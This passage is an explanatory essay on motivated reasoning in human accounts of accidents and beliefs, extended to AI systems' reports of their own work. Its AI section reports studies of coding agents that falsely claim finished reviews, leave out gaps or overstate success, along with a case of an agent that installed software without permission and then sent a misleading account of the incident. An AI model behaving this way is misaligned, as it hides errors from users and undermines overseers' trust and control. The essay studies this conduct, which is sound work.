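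The regulator had reasons to prefer a low figure, and some of the plant's monitors had gone off the scale, so the estimates relied partly on calculation. In 1997, Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed local cancer records and argued that the doses might have been higher. But several state and federal agencies had tested the air, milk and water themselves. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh later followed about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles, and after twenty years found no consistent evidence that the radiation had increased deaths from cancer.

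Someone who judged both claims by the company's honesty would have been wrong about the second, which concerned radiation outside the fence. The claim about the reactor depended at first on the company's word, but other people could measure the radiation. For the dose to be much higher than reported, they would have had to make the same error independently.

### Where an inquiry stops

People usually learn the truth about cases like these from an inquiry, but an inquiry can stop at a comforting cause. According to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, investigators work backwards from an accident until the evidence runs out, they reach something familiar enough to count as an explanation, or they find something they know how to fix. They can stop for any of these reasons without having found the most important cause.

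John Carroll, who studied how nuclear plants review their own incidents, used the term *root cause seduction* in a 1995 paper for the attraction of finding a single cause. Finding one ends the reviewers' uncertainty and lets them start on the repair. Wilson and Gilbert found that people get similar relief from any explanation, but here a whole organisation may act on the explanation.

Blaming the accident at Three Mile Island on the operators alone would have reassured people living near other plants and the company that built the reactor. The operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Kemeny's commission found that a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months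 earlier, and that operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned about it, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Replacing one crew was unlikely to solve the problem, because operators at both plants had misread the same situation.

Investigators' training can also determine where they stop looking for causes. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) compared eight Swedish manuals for accident investigation. Each manual was based on a certain view of how accidents happen and directed investigators towards causes that fitted it. Lundberg and his colleagues summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". An investigator with a checklist of human errors will probably find an error, since somebody nearly always did something wrong. But the study covered manuals, not investigations, and an experienced investigator may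 ignore the manual.

The Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident has separate chapters on the decision to launch, the history of the joint, the weakness of NASA's safety programme and the pressure to fly more often, although the commission could have blamed only the O-ring. Replacing the O-ring would have fixed the joint, but not NASA's loose rules for turbine blades.

Tracing causes further back doesn't always bring an inquiry closer to the truth. "The system failed" can be a comforting conclusion too, especially for a manager who made a bad decision within it. Each further step also needs its own evidence. Wilesmith was right that infected feed was spreading BSE, and the government banned that kind of feed for cattle and sheep in 1988. But he arrived at the scrapie theory when he went one step further back and asked how the feed had become infected.

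## Why do people accept motivated reasoning they can recognise?

Kunda thought that people need a case that looks objective for what they want to believe, and don't notice their wishes shaping it. If so, anyone who did notice would try to correct for it. The wife would stop relying on the surgeon's account, or at least check it, once she saw that she believed it because it spared her. Many psychologists have accepted this view, partly because people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves.

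### The bias blind spot

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes a survey in which Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and rated how much they and the average American showed each one. They rated themselves as less biased on all eight. Students comparing themselves with classmates in a seminar gave similar answers, as did travellers at San Francisco airport comparing themselves with other people flying from there that day.

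Psychologists call this gap between ratings of others and ratings of oneself the *bias blind spot*. It is an indirect measure, because Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American. The members of a seminar can't all be less biased than the seminar's average, so some must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which.

Pride probably explains part of it, but the same people readily admitted to procrastinating and fearing public speaking. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross think the difference lies in what people can observe in themselves. People can feel their dread of giving a speech, but when their wishes make weak evidence look strong, they just see strong evidence. They search their thoughts for bias, find none, and conclude that they have been fair. The three researchers call this misplaced faith in looking inward the *introspection illusion*.

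Harvard students reported judging their own bias mainly by looking for it in their thoughts, and other students' bias mainly by considering how people in general behave. Looking inward may even make people underestimate their own bias more. In another study, some people compared themselves with their peers, while others only imagined doing so. Those who made the comparison thought a wish to look good had affected them less than the others thought it would affect them. This was true even of those who had rated themselves above their peers.

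Disagreement adds to the blind spot. People tend to assume they see things as they are, so when someone with the same information disagrees, they look for something wrong with that person. In one experiment, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. Those told they had done well thought the test was reasonably valid, those told they had done badly did not, and both groups were more likely to see bias in their partner's opinion than in their own. The wife may likewise think the brother's grudge against the hospital has affected his judgment, while he thinks she is protecting herself, and both could be right.

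Pronin and her co-authors acknowledge that people sometimes notice self-interest influencing them, and often admit afterwards that they were unfair. But they thought it would be perverse for someone to know that an influence was making a judgment less accurate and not change it.

### Knowing about a bias and approving of it

Some people come close to knowingly accepting motivated reasoning when they think the motive is moral. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) first looked at how people judge other people's beliefs. In the study, 839 people in the US each read one of six stories. In one, a woman's husband has a rare cancer that only 15% of patients survive for more than a year, and her optimism would help the family. In another, a man hears strong evidence that an old friend kept cocaine in his room, and the friend begs to be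 believed.

Participants estimated what a perfectly detached computer would conclude from everything the character knew, and then said what the character ought to believe. They recommended more hopeful beliefs than they thought the evidence supported, so they were considering more than the evidence. They accepted less evidence as sufficient for a morally good belief, and sometimes recommended a belief even when they said the character lacked enough evidence for it.

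Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, tested whether people also apply this standard to themselves or want only evidence for their own beliefs. They asked 347 people about claims such as "God exists" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". Participants said how well their evidence supported each claim, whether they believed it, and what good believing it would do. They believed 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favoured, and 17% of the rest. But among the fifth of claims they considered most morally valuable to believe, they believed 43% of those they thought their evidence did not favour. They generally felt justified in doing so, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7. Expecting a belief to make their lives easier or make them better liked made no clear difference once moral value was taken into account.

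These answers don't establish that people can tell when a moral concern has changed their reasoning. To test this, Cusimano and Lombrozo needed a claim that many people would feel uncomfortable believing but few knew much about. They used two similar studies from the 1990s of restaurant customers in Houston. One found that ethnic minorities left smaller tips than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each of 700 participants read about one study. Of those who read that there was a difference, 53% accepted the finding, compared with 70% of those who read that there was none. Prior beliefs don't easily explain this, because people's guesses beforehand leaned slightly towards a difference.

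Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far a concern about respecting people of other races had affected them and the other participants.

| What participants read, and how they responded | Effect on themselves | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in tips (everyone) | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| A difference in tips, and accepted it | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| A difference in tips, and did not accept it | 4.5 | 4.6 |

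The blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less affected than others, disappeared among those who had most likely let a moral concern affect them. Overall, 60% of participants said the concern had influenced them by the right amount. When asked about wishful thinking instead of respect, people still thought they were less affected than others.

In a related experiment with 1,070 people, participants rated the study that found a difference as lower in quality if they knew its result (3.5 out of 7) than if they knew only its methods and aims (3.8). Those who knew the result also said that concern about racial respect had influenced them more. They did not report more influence from a similar concern about judging people by their sex, so they weren't just claiming any motive that sounded admirable. But they may not have noticed the influence at the time. Someone who has just criticised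 an uncomfortable study can infer, when asked, that discomfort probably played a part, but people may not be asked outside an experiment.

The last experiment tested people with opposing moral concerns. It used a Dutch study of 70 teenagers with gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between gender identity and sex at birth. After about two years on drugs that delay puberty, their psychological functioning had improved but their dysphoria had not. Each of 800 participants read one of these results. Those who worried more about teenagers regretting treatment were less likely to accept that functioning had improved and more likely to accept that dysphoria had not. Those who worried more about teenagers missing out on treatment they needed did the reverse. The pattern held after allowing for what participants had expected. People tended to name the concern that matched their response,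 and over three-quarters said they had given each concern the right weight.

If the same is true of accounts of accidents, people may detect a motive and still accept the account. The wife would probably reject "I believe the surgeon because it makes my life easier" as a reason. But she might accept "I believe her because it would be wrong to accuse someone who tried to save my husband", even though she knows that the surgeon fears a lawsuit and that she would like to be free of guilt. This goes beyond what the experiments tested, because nobody in them stood to gain from being believed.

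Some people may approve of comfort as a reason too. When Jettinghoff asked people which goals should guide their factual beliefs, many approved of social and emotional goals as well as moral ones, though moral goals had the most support. Only people who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-serving bias persists only because people can't recognise it. But people who often flatter themselves may come to approve of the habit, so the approval may not cause the bias. Disapproval may also protect people less when the motive is moral, as in the experiments with anecdotes described earlier.

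Jettinghoff's result seems to conflict with Cusimano and Lombrozo's finding that people disown wishful thinking. One possible reason is that Cusimano and Lombrozo averaged across all participants, which could hide a group that approves of wishful thinking. People may also approve of emotional goals in general but deny that such a goal influenced the judgment they have just made.

### Clifford's shipowner

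Whether people approve of believing something for its benefits is a separate question from whether they should. The mathematician and philosopher William Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that they never should. He imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. The owner suspects he ought to pay for an overhaul, but he reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops doubting the builders' honesty. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it leaves, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

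Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths because the owner had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, and says the owner is just as guilty, because his guilt depends on how he came to his belief. Clifford concludes, in a line that Cusimano and Lombrozo quote, that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

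Clifford argues that beliefs and actions can't be neatly separated, because someone who already believes the ship is safe, or wants to believe it, can't investigate fairly. This is his reply to the objection that the owner's fault was sending out the ship without an inspection, whatever he believed.

The wife's situation is a test of Clifford's rule. The pathologist has told her that the tissue suggests several possible causes, and she thinks the surgeon's account is about 60% likely to be true. She could ask the hospital for the full record, but she hasn't. She finds that believing the account outright would let her sleep. Clifford would say she has no right to believe it, even if it is true, and should ask for the record or leave the matter open. His rule is easier to defend for the shipowner, who risked other people's lives to save money, than for the wife, whose mistake might harm nobody.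 Clifford thought no belief was entirely private, since each careless one makes people more credulous. Her belief could also affect other patients, if it kept her from making a complaint that would have led the hospital to discover that the surgeon was patching joins that should have been remade.

### When James would let her believe it

The philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, which can conflict. Someone who believes nothing without proof will avoid many errors but also miss some truths. Clifford's rule gives priority to avoiding error, and James thought this choice itself came from feeling, in particular a fear of being fooled.

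James did not defend believing whatever one likes. He allowed feeling to decide only when a choice between beliefs meets four conditions:

- Both beliefs seem possible to the person (the choice is *live*).
- The person can't avoid choosing (it is *forced*).
- A lot depends on it, and the chance may not come again (it is *momentous*).
- The evidence can't settle it.

He also described beliefs that help make themselves true. Someone who waits for proof that a new acquaintance likes him may seem so cold that the friendship never starts.

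The wife's choice is live and may be momentous. It doesn't look forced, because she could suspend judgment. James's answer in the case of religion was that a person who suspends judgment loses the benefits of belief as surely as a disbeliever does. The wife could similarly argue that wondering whether she was to blame keeps her awake as much as being sure of it. But her choice fails James's last condition, that evidence can't settle the question, because the hospital record might settle it. If the hospital had lost the record and destroyed the tissue, James might let her believe the surgeon. Her belief can't help make the surgeon's account true, because the join has already leaked.

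The last condition is also the easiest to misjudge, because a person who fears what the record contains may be quick to decide that no record could settle the question.

### Can the stakes change how much evidence is enough?

Many philosophers now ask whether the consequences of being wrong affect how much evidence a person needs to believe something. The view that practical consequences do is called *pragmatic encroachment*, and the view that moral consequences do is called *moral encroachment*. For example, Renée Bolinger argues that beliefs which risk wronging someone require stronger evidence.

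For decisions, the effect of costs is simple to work out. Let $p$ be the chance that an account is true, $a$ the harm from relying on it if it is false, and $r$ the harm from refusing to rely on it if it is true. The expected harm is $(1-p)a$ from relying on it and $pr$ from refusing, so relying on it is better when

$$p>\frac{a}{a+r}$$

Suppose the wife is deciding whether to stop blaming herself. If undeserved guilt would be four times as bad as undeserved peace of mind, then $a$ is 1, $r$ is 4, and she needs $p$ above 0.2. Now suppose she and her husband are deciding whether the same surgeon should operate again. Trusting a careless surgeon might be nine times as bad as looking for a new surgeon unnecessarily, so they need $p$ above 0.9. If $p$ is 0.6, she should stop blaming herself, and they should look for a new surgeon.

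Opponents of encroachment say that the stakes should affect only the wife's decisions. She should think the account 60% likely in both cases, but decide differently because the consequences are different. Defenders reply that people can't assign a probability to everything, so they have to treat some things as settled, and what they can reasonably treat as settled depends on what could go wrong. The philosopher Jason Stanley uses the example of a couple who remember that their bank opens on Saturdays. Their memory is good enough to rely on if it hardly matters when they pay in a cheque, but perhaps not if they will miss an important bill unless the cheque is paid in by Monday.

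On the encroachment view, the wife could be justified in believing the account on Monday but not on Tuesday, when the surgeon proposes a second operation, even though she has learned nothing new about the first. Some people find this absurd, while defenders accept it as no stranger than the bank example. Even if a belief needs more evidence when being wrong is riskier, it might not need less when it is comforting. The wife would feel relieved if she believed the account, whether or not it was true, so her relief is a benefit of believing it rather than a harm from being wrong.

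Cusimano and Lombrozo decline to say that their participants reasoned badly, because morality may require asking for more evidence before accepting a harmful claim about a group. But this defence doesn't obviously apply to people who believe something while saying that their evidence doesn't favour it.

### Self-deception and blame

Clifford's shipowner is sincere, and whether he is to blame may depend on how he came to be sincere. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1980s that people deceive themselves intentionally. On his account, the surgeon would recognise that the bubbles point to a badly made join. Because that thought is painful, she sets out to make herself believe the join was well made, perhaps just by thinking about the patient's smoking whenever she remembers the bubbles.

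Self-deception seems to require a person to know the truth and be fooled about it at the same time. Davidson proposed that the mind can be divided, so that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as she never puts them together. Critics have doubted that anyone could carry out a plan to deceive herself, since it would work only if she didn't notice it.

Alfred Mele argued in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that no plan is needed. According to Mele, it is enough for a person to enter self-deception that

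1. the belief she acquires is false,
2. her wishes bias how she treats the evidence,
3. this bias causes the belief in the ordinary way, and
4. the evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better.

The surgeon could meet all four conditions without ever thinking the join was bad. The habits described earlier, such as stopping the search early or remembering the convenient facts, would be enough. If the join did fail by chance, she would not count as self-deceived under this definition, though she would have treated the evidence just as badly. Clifford made the same point with his second ship.

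José Luis Bermúdez objected to Mele's account that people deceive themselves about only a few of the many things they want to be true. Davidson can explain this by saying that people intend to deceive themselves only in those cases. Mele's answer draws on the idea that people test beliefs in ways that avoid the mistake they fear most. A surgeon might then examine bad news about herself closely when missing it would endanger her next patient, but dismiss it in another case. The puberty-blocker experiment fits this idea, since people demanded more from results that risked the mistake they feared most.

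If Davidson is right, the surgeon's self-deception is close to lying, because she has misled herself on purpose. If Mele is right, she is more like a careless driver, and how much to blame her depends on whether she could have noticed the bias and guarded against it. Neil Levy argued in 2004 that people often can't, so anyone who accepts Mele's kind of theory should stop presuming that self-deceived people are responsible for their self-deception. A surgeon has less of an excuse than most, because her profession gives her ways to check herself, such as asking a colleague to review the case.

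Neither theory quite fits people who know that a moral concern has influenced them and approve of that influence. They aren't hiding anything from themselves, and they haven't been careless. If they deserve blame, it must be for something like breaking Clifford's rule, and they may not accept that rule.

### A market for justifications

The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2023) that people often get others to find reasons for what they want to believe. He starts from Kunda's point that people need acceptable reasons, and adds that good reasons take time and skill to produce. When many people want to believe the same thing, someone who can supply reasons for it will find an audience, and may gain money, attention or status. Suppliers compete, and those who produce the most convincing justifications do best. The reasons count as rationalizations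 because the audience favoured the belief before hearing them.

Williams's main example is political media. He argues that commentators don't have to persuade a reluctant audience, because their audience has come looking for arguments. They don't have to lie either. Sincere commentators may be more convincing, and an audience can reward them for opinions they already held. If Williams is right, being bad at coming up with arguments does little to protect a person from false beliefs, because other people can supply the arguments. The wife might never have thought of a reason why a good join could fail on the fourth day, but the surgeon, the hospital and its insurer can all employ people who will think of one.

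A market in which people want justifications for their hopes is hard to tell from one in which they want the truth. In November 2020, the US channel Fox News projected that Joe Biden would win Arizona. Some viewers switched to a smaller channel, Newsmax, and messages released in a later lawsuit showed people at Fox worrying about losing their audience. These viewers may have wanted a channel that would justify their hopes, but someone who honestly believed that Donald Trump had won would also conclude that Fox was unreliable and look for a better source. People may also seek out arguments they don't need in order to believe, because they enjoy seeing opponents criticised or want something to say in conversation.

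The 43% figure is also a problem for Williams. If people can believe a morally attractive claim while admitting that their evidence doesn't favour it, they have less need for others to supply evidence. He could reply that moral reasons are also justifications, and that suppliers can provide those too. The surgeon's lawyer would then do better to remind the wife that blaming a doctor for bad luck is unfair than to send her studies of how often joins leak.

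Competition does not necessarily favour comforting accounts, either. Investors also reward people who explain events, but believing a bad excuse costs them money. The accounts a market supplies depend on what its customers want and on who is harmed by their mistakes. A voter who believes a false account of a recession suffers almost no harm from it, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. The wife would suffer more from believing a false account, but the next patient might suffer the most, and has no say in which account the wife accepts.

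## How accurate are the accounts that AI systems give of events?

AI systems now write many of the accounts that people rely on at work. One example is the report a coding agent writes after working on a task. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that can also open files, run commands and change software. It may work for an hour with nobody watching, so the person who assigned the task depends on its report, much as a patient's wife depends on the surgeon's account of an operation.

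### What "motivated" means for an AI system

Training can slant an AI system's accounts of events much as a motive slants a person's, even if the system has no wish to be believed and feels no comfort when it is. Developers have people or other programs grade a model's answers, then adjust the model so that highly graded answers become more likely. If graders prefer answers that agree with them or say that a task is finished, the model will produce more of these answers, including false ones.

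Suppose a grader sees only an agent's final report on a file review. The grader gives 1 point if the review looks complete, half a point if the report admits to skipping files, and nothing if the grader catches a false claim. If the grader catches one false claim in five, an agent that skips files averages 0.8 points by claiming it read them all and 0.5 by admitting it didn't. Training will then make false claims more common, and the grader would have to catch more than half of them to reverse this.

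False claims could also become common without ever being rewarded. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest that training tasks may be so easy that a model always does the work it reports. Training would then give the same reward to a model that reports what it did and to one that reports success regardless. The two would behave differently only on longer or more tedious tasks.

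The surgeon's explanation counted as motivated if she would not have given it without the threat of a lawsuit. By the same test, a model's account is motivated if the model would have given a different one had training rewarded something else. Developers could in principle check this by training two copies of the model with different graders, but no one can run a comparable experiment on a surgeon. Smyth and colleagues did not test either of their explanations.

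Models slanted by their training do not necessarily respond to motives as people do. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies from 2013 to 2016 with ten mostly small models released between 2023 and 2026. In one of the original studies, people who read about a US energy law moved closer to their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. The researchers gave the models the same texts and questions, then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support for a policy changed the models' support in the same direction.

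The models' orderings never closely matched people's. Only 3 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53 (1 would mean the same ordering as people), for GPT-4o mini (2024) in the energy study. Models were more like people when they rated the strength of arguments, but only in one of the two studies that asked for this. Many models also declined to answer, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be compared in all four studies.

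Telling a model that it will have to justify its party affiliation may have little effect on a model that has none. In one study, giving some models demographic profiles did not make them match people's reasoning either, although Pate and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which models with assigned identities did reason more like motivated people. All of these experiments tested cues in a prompt, and a model could ignore such cues but still have learned in training to make its work sound finished.

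### What goes wrong in reports of work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports that agents had written for real software developers. They looked for cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. An agent may also back down when it was right, so they compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. The record could not settle 56 of the 395 claims. They sorted the other 339 into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

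| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent said a plugin should start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real service. It froze. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented one suspected cause of a fault as established. |
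| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "healthy" because of a check on the old one. |

These percentages describe only the false or unsupported claims that developers caught and agents admitted. They don't show how often agents make such claims, and even the proportions of each kind may be misleading, because some are easier to catch than others. A developer who tries a fix and gets the same error will notice that the report was wrong, but may never count the pending tasks.

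Many of the agents had done real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A developer who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong with the report.

The faulty explanations are closest to the accounts of accidents discussed earlier, because both give causes for events. In one case, an app played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio, and the final report stated as fact that this component was outputting no audio. Nothing the agent had observed ruled out the other components.

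To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues checked a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as well as claims that the evidence contradicted, so some of those 162 reports may have contained nothing false. They warn against treating the figure as an estimate for their whole collection of conversations, which covers only developers who chose to publish their logs.

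### How often agents claim work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues measured false claims more directly by giving agents work whose completion a computer could check. In each of five tasks, an agent had to review a set of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and report the scope of its review. The files were small enough for every model to handle. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's search results included even one line found only in that file.

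They tested twelve models released in 2026, running each task 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of those runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what the agents wrote in their reports about the unread files. The last three columns of the table are percentages of the runs with unread files.

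| Model | Reviews left incomplete | Falsely claimed to be complete | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
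| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either falsely claimed to have covered everything (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually did not mention what it had skipped, while Claude Opus 5 often made a false claim but never just left the gap out.

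On these tasks, an agent's claim to have read everything was weak evidence that it had. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, agents would be only about 1.9 times (1/0.528) as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false. Since only 32% of reviews were complete, such a claim was at most 47% likely to be true.

The false claims also hid mistakes. The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew that something might be missing. The 32% miss rate shows that an agent can truthfully report opening every file and still give an inaccurate account of what the files contain. In 18% of the runs that opened every file,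 the agent read less than half of the text.

Six of the models opened more files when they were required to share the work among helper agents. But among the resulting reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

If training causes AI systems to give misleading accounts, better training should make such accounts less common. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its 2025 model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Training could still be the cause, because a model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

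These rates probably don't apply to everyday use. The researchers made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse than it would on other tasks.

### Two accounts of one incident

An agent can also describe the same event differently depending on who asks and how. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that used the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a university laboratory's daily operations. A second agent had told it not to install a tool. Six hours later it began installing the tool anyway, adding 107 components and overwriting its list of existing ones, until the head of the laboratory noticed and told it to stop. When he said he had not approved the installation, the agent admitted its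 error and said it had taken his word "continué", meaning "keep talking", as permission.

About 18 hours after the incident, without being asked, the agent told the second agent that "the process failed because a necessary dependency" was missing, and asked for a better way to install such software. The agent did not mention in this message that the installation was unauthorised or that most of it had succeeded. When the head of the laboratory later questioned it in a structured debrief, the agent described a serious breach of its orders. It said of its response to "continué", "This is a classic case of motivated reasoning."

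The unprompted message was right about why the last step had failed, but it was a reassuring and misleading account of the incident. The agent had already admitted the error once, so the omission is hard to explain as a failure to recognise the problem, though the earlier conversation may no longer have been in the text the agent was working from.

The debrief was more critical of the agent, but that doesn't make it a reliable account of why the agent acted. The questions, and what the agent had been told since the incident, may have led it to produce the kind of confession a reader would expect. Cuadros and Maiga therefore treat the debrief as a story the model generated afterwards and rely on the system's logs to establish what happened. This is a single case, and Cuadros both built the system and took part in the incident. Still, it shows that an agent's account of the same event can change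 substantially, so an investigator who had heard only one version could not have judged how far to trust it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Logs can show whether an agent opened a file, but not why it gave a particular answer. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, and its explanation mentions only his chest pain. If changing only his age changes the prediction, then age affected it too. The explanation may still be *plausible*, meaning that it seems reasonable to a reader, but it isn't fully *faithful*, because it leaves out something that helped produce the prediction. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, for example if it correctly cites an irrelevant detail that the model relied on.

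Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be a rationalization for an answer that something else produced, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of rationalization inside three small models, Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Qwen-3-8B (2025) and Gemma-3-4B (2025). They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favoured answer A. If the model chose A only when given the hint, they called its reasoning motivated. If it chose A either way, the hint simply matched the answer it gave without it. They focused on cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

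A language model passes long lists of numbers through many layers of calculation. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. Given one case where the model went on to switch and one where it did not, a probe applied before the model had written any reasoning would rank them correctly 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This early probe distinguished answers that depended on the hint from answers that merely agreed with it about as well as GPT-5 nano (2025), which read the entire chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

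They also tested whether a probe could identify which answer the hint had favoured. For Qwen on one set of questions, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. This fits the idea that the model returns to the hint when it settles on an answer, though its written reasoning never mentions the hint.

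But the probe may be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision the model has already made, because a model is probably more likely to follow a hint on hard questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probe uses and whether those features cause the switch. Following an expert's hint can also be sensible when one is unsure. The explanation is unfaithful because the model follows the hint and then justifies the answer as if it had reached it alone. The experiment is about rationalization more than motive, because nothing in it made answer A more rewarding for the model.

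### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, all released in 2025. Each model made decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and explained them. Five other AI models then predicted what it would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

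$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

Every model's explanations improved predictions of its answers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, which is a rise of about 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. Perfect prediction was impossible because a model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and the highest possible gain was about 78%.

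Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes what the model did. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped slightly more in all five families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. For Gemma 3, the difference was under 2 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply, but the small, consistent advantage of the models' own explanations suggests some self-knowledge.

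Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to the principle it had stated.

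Explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, and most with predicting diabetes, where it was 43%. In the task of predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation was changed, but not when race or sex was. This is some evidence against the idea that models had learned to hide socially unacceptable reasons. They may instead have trouble describing how they combine the facts that matter most to a task.

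These results are a good reason not to dismiss what models say about themselves, but they show only how useful explanations are on average. A user often has just one explanation to judge. The predictors were also AI models, so explanations might help people more or less than they helped the predictors. And the models had no obvious incentive to misdescribe how they had classified a patient, unlike a coding agent whose training may have rewarded it for sounding as if it had finished a task. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations remain informative when a model has such an incentive.

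## Can people tell when an AI's account is wrong?

AI users rarely have the logs and repeated trials that researchers use to check models, but they can often read a model's chain of thought. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affected later ones.

### Reading a chain of thought as a record

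Levy and his co-authors gave 15 school maths problems to two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and split the models' reasoning into sentences. They deleted one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original. They turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so only the deletion could have changed the meaning.

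Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem and an AI model's reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the marked sentence whose deletion would change the target, and they were shown how the changed target would begin. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well pick the sentence that repeats the distance from the problem.

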